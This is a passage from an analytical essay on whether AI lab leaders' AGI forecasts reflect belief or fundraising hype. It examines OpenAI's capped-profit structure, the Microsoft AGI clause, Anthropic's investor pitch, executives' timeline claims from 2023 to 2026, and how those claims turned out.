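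Anyone who sincerely believed the scaling hypothesis and wanted to build AGI therefore had to raise billions of dollars. A founder who talked about scaling but seemed content with a few million would have looked less sincere. But a salesperson who believed none of it would also have tried to raise billions, so the fundraising is almost no evidence of whether a founder was sincere.

The hypothesis is also very convenient for a company that needs money, because the company can use either a good or a bad result to justify building a larger model. It can take a model's success as evidence that scaling works and attribute a failure to the model being too small. Predictions about the loss curve can be tested, but the looser belief that more compute will eventually produce AGI is much harder to disprove, which makes motivated reasoning easier.

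OpenAI's offer to investors is more informative than its desire for their money. In March 2019 it announced that it would focus exclusively on new technology, not commercial products (OpenAI, 2019). It hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". A company that only wanted money would probably have promised a product. By 2020, however, the prospect of AGI was apparently not enough to attract the further investment OpenAI needed. It had to show that it could earn revenue before AGI, so it built its first product.

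### The capped-profit company

OpenAI made that offer when it set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. The new company could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees, but it capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The company raised over $100 million in that round from backers including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

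Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their financial interests. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

A founder who privately thought AGI was a fantasy could easily have agreed to the cap. Very few start-ups return 100 times an early investment, so the founder would have given up almost nothing. The cap also worked as an advertisement, since limiting investors to 100 times their money implies that they might otherwise make more. Altman reinforced that impression by saying that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft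 In Human History*). But for a founder who did expect AGI, the cap protected an enormous sum for the nonprofit.

A dispute on the board is slightly better evidence. Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected that the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Notes from the time record that he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. The lab had no products, so a high value would have rested mainly on what it might build. Karnofsky was arguing to his fellow directors, not to investors, so he at least seems to have taken the possibility of very large returns seriously.

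The operating agreement for the subsidiary in which Microsoft later invested advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The subsidiary might never make a profit and had no obligation to. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes another passage that put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit.

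Most of this is what a careful lawyer would write for a risky company with an unusual purpose, because such language makes it harder for disappointed investors to sue. The remark about money after AGI offers less legal protection. Someone at OpenAI may have meant it, or may have liked how it made the company sound. Including it did OpenAI little harm either way, and investors did not behave as if they were making donations. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

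OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company's ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported Mowshowitz's argument that the nonprofit should have received over half.

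This exchange looks odd if the directors expected AGI to make OpenAI extremely rich. The journalist Garrison Lovely, using estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, calculated that AGI might make the company worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, most of that would have gone to the nonprofit, whereas its 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. Directors who thought such success unlikely would have found the exchange much easier to accept. But OpenAI said investors would not provide enough capital without ordinary shares, and a director who believed this might sensibly prefer a quarter of an AGI company to most of one that ran out of money. The need for capital therefore makes it hard to tell from this exchange what the directors believed.

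### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before OpenAI's researchers published their measurements in the scaling paper, so the paper cannot have persuaded Microsoft. OpenAI raised the money on a belief it had formed from its work on Dota and its early language models.

Talk of AGI had reached Microsoft earlier but had little effect. In a message quoted in Arab News' *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI’s founding*, Nadella wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. His chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Microsoft turned OpenAI down, then invested about a year and a half later.

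Microsoft went on to invest $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In April 2022, as he prepared for the largest of these deals, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Someone could have this fear without believing in AGI, as long as they thought language models would be an important product. So OpenAI's biggest investor had good commercial reasons to invest, and AGI talk may have mattered less to it than critics of the labs assume.

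The first deal also set off a quarrel inside OpenAI about what would happen if another lab got close to AGI. OpenAI's charter had promised that if the other project valued safety, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. Amodei gave Altman a list of safety demands, with keeping this "merge and assist" promise at the top, and Altman agreed. According to Tech Brew's summary of Amodei's notes, he discovered as the deal was closing that Microsoft would be able to block any such merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

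Amodei's demand is fairly good evidence that he took AGI seriously. The promise mattered only if some lab might approach AGI, and insisting on it in private could only make a billion-dollar deal harder to close. If Amodei's notes are accurate, Altman's conduct suggests that he cared more about the deal than the promise. He could still have expected AGI and thought OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers to build it.

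### The AGI clause

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft rights only to what OpenAI built before AGI. This limit changed several times, and Willison (2026) traced its wording from 2019 to 2026 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

| Date | How the companies would recognise AGI | What it would mean for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide | No rights to the AGI technology |
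| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | No rights to the AGI technology |
| October 2025 | Independent experts would verify OpenAI's declaration | Loss of exclusive rights and of access to new research methods, but not of models and products, which it could use until 2032 |
| April 2026 | No test mentioned in the new terms | No stated effect on its licence or its share of revenue |

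When OpenAI announced Microsoft's 2019 investment, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. It later said on its website that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that the licences and other commercial terms did not cover AGI (CryptoSlate, *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). The definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, and its vagueness benefited OpenAI because OpenAI's board could decide when Microsoft's rights ended.

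A company that thought AGI was fiction might still have asked for this clause in 2019. OpenAI's researchers had joined a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and the clause reassured them that OpenAI had not sold the mission to Microsoft. Microsoft may also have agreed to it easily. If it put the chance of AGI at one in a thousand, and thought it would lose rights worth $50 billion, the expected cost was $50 million, or 5% of its first investment. People who expected AGI would have wanted such a clause, but because others might have wanted it too, it is only mild evidence that OpenAI expected AGI.

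The profit test in the 2023 agreement mostly helped Microsoft. OpenAI's systems would count as AGI only once they were able to generate the maximum profit, $100 billion, to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Microsoft's rights would therefore end only when OpenAI could afford to pay what it owed. The words "able to generate" left OpenAI some room to argue that it had met the test, since a system might be able to earn that much long before it had done so. The test is little evidence of anyone's beliefs, because a believer could accept it on the grounds that real AGI would easily earn $100 billion, and a sceptic could treat it as an ordinary sales target.

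Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that its rights to models and products now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI. Seeking rights to post-AGI models suggests that Microsoft thought the term could someday apply to something, but not necessarily that it believed in AGI. It may have feared that OpenAI would build AGI, or only that OpenAI would announce it and thereby end Microsoft's rights.

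The panel addressed the problem Aguilera Briones identified with verdicts on AGI by taking the final decision away from a party that stood to profit from it, but it never had to rule. In February 2026 the companies stated that their definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. It would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit that a report cited by GeekWire put at $38 billion. Willison concluded from the new wording that the AGI clause was dead.

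Brockman made his remark about "the AGI era" in an interview a little over four months later. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have had reason to read the interview closely, even though it wasn't a formal declaration. Since April 2026, OpenAI's executives have been able to claim AGI without starting a dispute over billions of dollars, so such claims are now weaker evidence of what they believe.

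### Anthropic's founders leave

Amodei's relationship with Altman got worse after the Microsoft deal. According to Amodei's notes, Altman told him and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. The executive denied it. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". In 2020 the Amodeis and five colleagues left to found Anthropic, partly because, Fortune reported, they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much.

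Kaplan, Dario Amodei and two others who wrote the scaling paper were among Anthropic's founders. Soon after GPT-3 confirmed their equation, they left a lab that already had Microsoft's money and computers. Starting a second lab on the same principle would have been a strange choice if they had thought scaling was only a sales pitch. But leaving could also benefit them financially, since founders can own far more of a new company than employees own of an old one, and the quarrel with Altman was reason enough to go.

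Their own equation meant they could not avoid the commercial pressures they had disliked. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the company raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, also an early investor in DeepMind. This was not much for a large AI lab. If compute costs rise as in the table of training runs above, $124 million pays for two cuts of 10% but not a third.

### The 2023 pitch

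In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned a model ten times more capable than the best AI of the day and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Anthropic suggested that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

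That prediction was useful for raising money, since an investor who believed the race would be over by 2026 could not wait a few years to see which company did best. It also seemed to conflict with Anthropic's reputation for caution, because the company was worried about a race but was asking for money to win one. Some readers defended the company by suggesting that it wanted to stay level with OpenAI while keeping ahead of newcomers. That is possible, but it requires a strained reading of "anyone" in a document written for investors.

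The scaling law gives little support to the idea of an uncatchable lead. If a leader spends 8.2 times as much as its rival on compute, the rival's loss is only about 11% higher. The leader would stay out of reach only if small differences in loss mattered a great deal, the best models helped build their successors, or the leader's revenue paid for computers that nobody else could afford. Someone could sincerely have believed any of these in 2023. But the prediction was much more confident than the published evidence justified, so it fits the definition of hype even if everyone at Anthropic believed it.

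The financial part of the prediction looks better now than it did then. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion in October 2026, shortly before its shares began trading. Few newcomers could match that spending. The technical part looks worse. In April 2026 Willison described DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, as almost on the frontier at a fraction of the price. That put a rival close behind in the year when the leaders were supposed to be pulling away, but Anthropic's prediction was about the generations of models that come after 2026, so it could still turn out to be right.

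## Public timeline claims, fundraising and how the claims turned out, 2023–2025

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the heads of the labs a far larger audience. Over the next three years, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who started the lab xAI in 2023, all made public forecasts about AGI or something close to it. All except Hassabis were raising money for much of that time. It is now possible to check when they made their claims and, for the deadlines that have passed, whether the claims came true.

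### What four executives said

| Date | Speaker and audience | Words used | What the words referred to | Nearest funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Altman, OpenAI's blog | "AGI could happen soon or far in the future" | AI generally smarter than humans | Microsoft's $10 billion, one month earlier |
| May 2023 | Hassabis, *Wall Street Journal* conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Human-level cognition | None (Google owns DeepMind) |
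| August 2023 | Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | "could happen in two or three years" | AI that seems like a well-educated person for an hour of conversation | Up to $4 billion from Amazon, seven weeks later |
| April 2024 | Musk, interview with the head of Norway's oil fund | "probably next year, within two years" | AI smarter than the smartest human | xAI's $6 billion, seven weeks later |
| September 2024 | Altman, personal blog | "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" | Not defined | OpenAI's $6.6 billion, nine days later |
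| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | "could come as early as 2026" | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | $4 billion from Amazon, six weeks later |
| December 2024 | Musk, post on X | "by the end of 2025" (which he called increasingly likely) | AI smarter than any single human | xAI's next $6 billion, the same month |
| 6 January 2025 | Altman, personal blog | "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" | Not specified | OpenAI's $40 billion round, 12 weeks later |
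| 20 January 2025 | Altman, post on X | "cut your expectations 100x" | AGI, not defined | The same round, ten weeks later |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, letter to the US government | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "Powerful AI", with four listed properties | Anthropic's $3.5 billion, three days earlier |
| 10 March 2025 | Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations | "in three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Code, without saying whose | The same round, one week earlier |
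| March 2025 | Hassabis, journalists in London | "over the next five to 10 years" | A system with all the complicated capabilities of people | None |
| August 2025 | Altman, CNBC | "not a super useful term" | AGI | Talks on a share sale at about $500 billion, the same month |

Altman's statements from January 2025 are the hardest to reconcile. On 5 January Bloomberg published an interview in which he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. OpenAI had a five-level scale, from chatbots to AI that could do the work of a whole organisation, and he thought each level was one that some people would call AGI. The next day he announced that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. He didn't say what that understanding was, though Time pointed readers to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

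Two weeks later there were rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that fans had inferred this from teasers OpenAI's employees posted while Altman and his staff were promoting a new series of models. Altman replied that OpenAI had not built AGI and was not about to release it. This is consistent with his blog post, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't built yet. But he had helped to raise the expectations he was complaining about.

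### One forecast at three strengths

Anthropic stated its forecast in three different ways in March 2025. In its letter to the White House's science office, Anthropic (2025) defined powerful AI as a system that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on its own through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. Anthropic wrote that such AI "could" emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

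In the summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected these systems to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he wrote there that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Amodei gave a third version on 10 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected, with 70 or 80 percent confidence, models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four years". He also said that progress might stop within months and that people might then laugh at him for ten years. His forecast covered March 2027 to March 2029, so it began at about the time the period on Anthropic's website ended.

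Though cautious elsewhere, the letter stated flatly that someone would build powerful AI during the Trump administration, which ends in January 2029. That matches what Amodei told the Council, but the summary on the website matches neither statement. Whoever wrote the summary may simply have been careless, but people are slower to notice mistakes that help them, and this one made the forecast more impressive.

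The government was also an audience that mattered. In the letter, Anthropic asked it for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and much wider use of AI in federal agencies. These requests seem more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away.

### Did claims get bolder near fundraising?

The timing of some predictions makes them look like fundraising hype. Altman wrote that superintelligence could arrive in a few thousand days, and OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion round nine days later. In the same month that xAI announced $6 billion in new funding, Musk predicted that AI would surpass any single human within about a year.

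But Altman also made his most cautious statements when OpenAI was raising money. A month after Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI, he wrote that AGI might be far off. He told people to cut their expectations the day before he went to the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. About ten days later, news broke that OpenAI was discussing a funding round with SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. In August 2025, current and former OpenAI employees were reportedly hoping to sell shares at a valuation of about $500 billion. That month, according to Milmo and Kerr's *‘It’s missing something’*, Altman told reporters that GPT-5 lacked "many things quite important", including the ability to keep learning after its release.

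Modest statements may also help to raise money, by making the speaker sound trustworthy. But a theory that treats both bold and modest statements as salesmanship can't be tested by looking at what people said.

The comparison is also difficult because the labs raise money so often. Investments in Anthropic became public in May, September and October 2023, March and November 2024, and January, March, September and November 2025. Of all the days from 2023 to 2025, 73% fell within 60 days of an investment becoming public. Amodei's AGI forecasts in the table come from three separate periods, and all three fall within that window. That would happen by chance 39% of the time (0.73³).

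New models also complicate the comparison, as Astra did in September 2026. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, 11 days before Altman's post about superintelligence. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, closed its $3.5 billion round and sent its letter to the government, all within about ten days. Anthropic cited that model on its website as evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon.

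Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of whether executives' AGI claims become bolder when their companies are raising money. A good study would collect every forecast the executives made, including those journalists ignored, because a table of famous quotations would overrepresent the boldest statements. People who did not know the dates would rate how bold each statement was. The researchers would then compare statements made during funding negotiations with those made at other times, while accounting for new models. They would also need to know when the negotiations began, which companies usually keep secret.

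Comparing the executives gives the critics slightly more support. Hassabis did not need outside investors, and he gave longer timelines than Amodei or Musk. But he also used a demanding definition of AGI, and his colleague Shane Legg, who did not need outside investors either, gave a 50% chance of a less demanding kind by 2028. The comparison covers only four executives, and their different definitions could explain the whole difference in timelines.

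### Moving dates and moving definitions

As his deadlines have approached, Musk has mostly moved the date rather than changed what he predicts. He has used roughly the same standard each time, so the slip is easy to see. In July 2020, three years before he founded xAI, he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said at Davos that this might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

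Musk's 2020 forecast also suggests that he did not invent his short timelines to raise money for xAI. In 2024, when he was raising billions for the company, his expected date was a few months later than the one he gave in 2020.

Altman has been much less consistent about what AGI means. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) contrasted Altman's confidence in January 2025 with his remark in August that AGI wasn't a useful term. The reversal was smaller than it looked, because he had called the term sloppy the day before he published his confident January blog post. In June he had told a business conference that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter" and that the same person will often define it differently (AI Magazine, 2025).

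Altman still used the term "AGI" when it suited him. He described GPT-5 as a significant step on the path to AGI, according to Milmo and Kerr. That same week, when CNBC asked whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, he answered that the term wasn't very useful (Newsio, 2025, reposting CNBC's story). A sincere person could say both, but someone who calls a product a step towards AGI should be willing to explain how far away AGI is.

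He may have had a legal reason to avoid doing so, because OpenAI was renegotiating its agreement with Microsoft that summer and the AGI clause was still in force. A careful chief executive would have been vague about AGI on television regardless of what he believed.

In December 2025, Altman suggested that AGI might already have gone "whooshing by". Windows Central complained that the industry had never agreed on a clear meaning for the term. Claiming success required only a standard that existing models could meet, not a new forecast or result. OpenAI was reportedly discussing another very large funding round at the time.

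Definitions can also become more demanding. According to AI Magazine, Altman said at the June conference that most people would have called that year's ChatGPT AGI if they had seen it about five years earlier. He is probably right about many of them. When people see a system that can converse fluently but cannot remember last week's conversation, they learn that the two abilities are separate and start asking for both.

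Investors also adjust the definition of AGI. Aaron Rosenberg, a venture capitalist and former head of strategy at DeepMind, told Milmo and Kerr that a narrower kind of AGI was within reach in five years. He defined it as performing at the 80th percentile of people in 80% of economically relevant digital tasks. His forecast is more useful than most because he stated a threshold.

### When AI would write the code

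Amodei's forecast about code is easier to check than most because it has a number and a deadline. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025, and said it "may" be writing essentially all of it by March 2026. Many people who repeated the forecast left out his statement that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how the parts should fit together.

He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all code, he was badly wrong. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports a survey from the third quarter of 2025 in which developers said that AI assisted with an average of 23.5% of their code. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast and got an F, along with an estimate that only 20% to 25% of the code people put into use came from AI. A chatbot's estimate is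 not strong evidence, but this one is close to the survey result.

The forecast looks better if it applied only to Anthropic:

| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code, according to Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code, estimated by Redwood Research |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code, according to Anthropic |
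| September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions, according to Anthropic's prospectus |

Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's main body of software. The October figure comes from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The paper draws on conversations with people at Anthropic and concludes that Claude wrote 90% of the merged code in only a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90% if all code that was at all useful is counted, including scripts that people ran once and threw away.

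Even at Anthropic, Claude's share of the code reached 90% about a year after the deadline. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the September figure from the amended prospectus, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) had reported it from the original filing in October. Redwood had expected it to take 9 to 15 months from the date of the forecast, instead of three to six. It took 18 months or a little less, so Redwood was also slightly optimistic, unless Anthropic's May figure of "over 80%" was too low. That is possible, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the figure as conservative. Anthropic's system for attributing code missed some of Claude's work, and some of the remainder came from other automatic tools.

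The forecast is more impressive than its grade because, when Amodei made it, Claude had until very recently been writing only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. Within seven months it was writing about half. Few outsiders would have predicted that, and someone inventing a number to please investors would have been lucky to get so close. But Amodei also told the Council that "we are not far" from 90% when Anthropic was nowhere near it. He was extrapolating a trend he trusted, but it sounded as if Anthropic had almost reached 90% already.

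Amodei's statements after the deadline are more damaging. In September 2025 he put the share at "70, 80, 90%". Then he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether Claude wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams but "not uniformly". Reporters published the first answer. Redwood Research was more troubled by these statements than by the original mistake, and rightly so, because anyone can get a forecast wrong but Amodei could have asked someone for the current figure. InterCapital lists a funding round that September in which Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so he had reasons to want people to think the company's progress was on schedule.

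Redwood also estimated how much the error should count against Amodei as a forecaster. It read his words as giving about a 65% chance that the share would reach 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. Suppose a sceptic had given that outcome 80%. A standard way to compare two forecasters is:

evidence in bits = log₂(sceptic's probability ÷ Amodei's probability)

Here the sceptic gains log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35), or 1.2 bits, close to the "little over 1 bit" that Redwood's author would have expected to win. One bit doubles the odds that the sceptic is the better forecaster, but it would take several such misses to show that Amodei's forecasts were worthless.

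The final part of Amodei's forecast was that AI "may" write essentially all code by March 2026. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, had not written any code himself for more than two months. AI was writing all the code for some engineers, but Anthropic's own figures show that this was not true across the company. Because Amodei said only "may", his forecast can't be called wrong.

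### What a 90% share means

A high share of AI-written code does not by itself show that people do less of the work. If engineers write as much as before and Claude adds nine lines for each of theirs, Claude's share is 90%, even though it has replaced none of their work. According to the prospectus, engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At 45 times the volume, an engineer who still typed as much as in 2024 would account for only 2.2% of the total.

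Writing 45 times as much code also does not mean making 45 times as much progress. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic put a typical engineer's code output at eight times its earlier level and warned that this "almost certainly" overstated the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without AI. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

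METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, listed some reasons for the gap. Claude may write longer code than a person would for the same job, and researchers may ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. Such programs might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. In one version of its calculation, METR estimated a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 times. It noted that Anthropic, in the safety report on its Mythos model, described the overall gain in research and development as "well short of" double.

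Simple arithmetic explains why the overall gain is smaller. If a fraction p of someone's work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If an engineer spends 40% of the day writing code and that part becomes 45 times faster, the whole job gets done only about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.009)), because deciding what to build, checking it and waiting for experiments still take as long as before. Amodei's forecast was therefore about a real change, but a listener who took 90% of code to mean 90% of programmers' work would have greatly overestimated the change.

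### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post, and Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

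Weil probably believed this claim, because a false one would have been easy to catch. He named specific problems to an audience that included Bloom, the person best placed to check them, and the claim was refuted almost at once. People at OpenAI were probably expecting a breakthrough, saw something that looked like one and announced it without asking Bloom, which is ordinary motivated reasoning. The real result wasn't what OpenAI had announced, but it was still useful, because an obscure paper that solves a problem under a different name can be hard to find.

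Seven months later, in May 2026, The Decoder reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, and this result held up. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n such pairs when n is large. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the maximum grows like n^(1 + ε), where ε shrinks towards zero as n increases. Disproving this requires showing that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) such pairs.

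This time nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Weil's earlier announcement was still false when he made it, but within a year OpenAI's models could do more than look up old answers.

The new result also fulfilled a forecast that Altman had made nine months earlier. In an August 2025 interview in which he dismissed the term AGI, he said he expected AI to make breakthroughs in areas such as mathematics within two years (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*).

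### How the claims stood in December 2026

| Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: AI like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Came true |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Failed |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Mostly came true |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of all code | September 2025 | Failed |
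| The same claim, for Anthropic alone | September 2025 | Failed, but came true about a year late |
| Altman, August 2025: AI breakthroughs in mathematics | August 2027 | Came true early |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, September 2024: superintelligence in a few thousand days | Early 2030s | Open |
| Hassabis, March 2025: AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

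Musk's claim fails because he compared AI with the smartest human in general, not with the best person at one task. In early 2026 AI could already beat experts at some kinds of work, but by Anthropic's account it was still clearly behind researchers in choosing what to work on. Altman's claim about agents was more accurate, because companies were paying for them by the end of 2025. InterCapital reports that Anthropic's coding agent passed $1 billion in annualised revenue that November. Altman had also said that agents might materially change companies' output in 2025, but there is less evidence for that.

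Altman's claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI isn't in the table because it had no deadline. Seven months after making it, he listed continual learning among the important things GPT-5 lacked. OpenAI may have had a plan for adding it, but "confident we know how" was a strong way to describe a plan when an important capability was still missing.

The successful forecasts were about particular abilities, while those about overall intelligence have either failed or can't be judged yet. This difference may have more to do with how easily each kind of forecast can be checked than with how good the forecasters were. Labs can see which skills are improving in their unreleased models, so they should be good at predicting those skills a year or two ahead, but that doesn't mean they know when one system will have them all.

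Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is the most interesting of those still open because it has only a few months left. By May 2026 mathematicians had verified an AI-produced proof that any of them would have been proud of, which is partial progress towards the first of the forecast's four properties. According to Anthropic, METR had also found that the company's Mythos model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, though the forecast mentioned tasks lasting up to weeks. Models can operate ordinary software and, through it, some laboratory equipment.

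Judgement seemed to be the largest gap. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude did better only about 20% of the time. Those results are from the spring, and the models have improved since. But according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude was still leading only a quarter of the work of building Anthropic's next models in September.

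If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, the claim on Anthropic's website that it "will" emerge by then would be wrong. The letter's claim that it "could" would be very hard to call wrong, and Amodei's own range would have two years left. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin would be small in a forecast for 2050, but it can be as long as the whole period covered by a forecast made two years ahead.

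Amodei spends money as though he takes that uncertainty seriously. When Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power if AGI was so close, he explained that a company that bought enough to match the revenue it hoped for could go bankrupt if that revenue came even a year late. One would expect this from someone who believes in a short timeline without being sure of it, and Amodei expressed about that level of confidence in his public remarks to the Council.

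In October 2025, Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a mistake in its forecast of powerful AI, as Amodei had been with his prediction about code. It wanted Anthropic to revise the forecast during 2026 if the company no longer expected it to come true, because after the deadline outsiders would be able to see the mistake for themselves.

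## The argument that AGI talk works as hype, 2023–2026

When a forecast about AI fails, the forecaster can issue a new one. Musk has done this for years and has still raised billions for xAI. Long before the AI boom, researchers in a field called the sociology of expectations were studying how promises about a future technology change what people fund and build now, and how those promises survive disappointment. Their work gives critics of AGI talk their strongest argument, because it explains how such talk could attract enormous sums even if everyone involved were honest.

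### How a promise becomes a requirement

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) examines a research project at the chemicals company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. Van Lente's central claim is that people turn promises into requirements. Once managers accept that a technology could be important, they ask whether the team has met its next target instead of whether to work on the technology at all.

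*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) points out that promises matter most before there is a product, because investors must keep paying for something whose usefulness nobody has demonstrated. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes more generally how a promise can bring in money, talent and legitimacy, which then make the promise more likely to come true.

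With AGI, the process would work like this:

1. A founder says that AGI may be possible within ten years. Investors who find this plausible provide money, and researchers who want to build AGI join the company.
2. Rivals have to respond, because their own investors ask about AGI and their best researchers get other offers. Musk felt this pressure in 2015, when he chose the $1 billion figure for OpenAI's launch.
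3. Journalists, officials and other investors see the spending and take it as a sign that well-informed people expect AGI.
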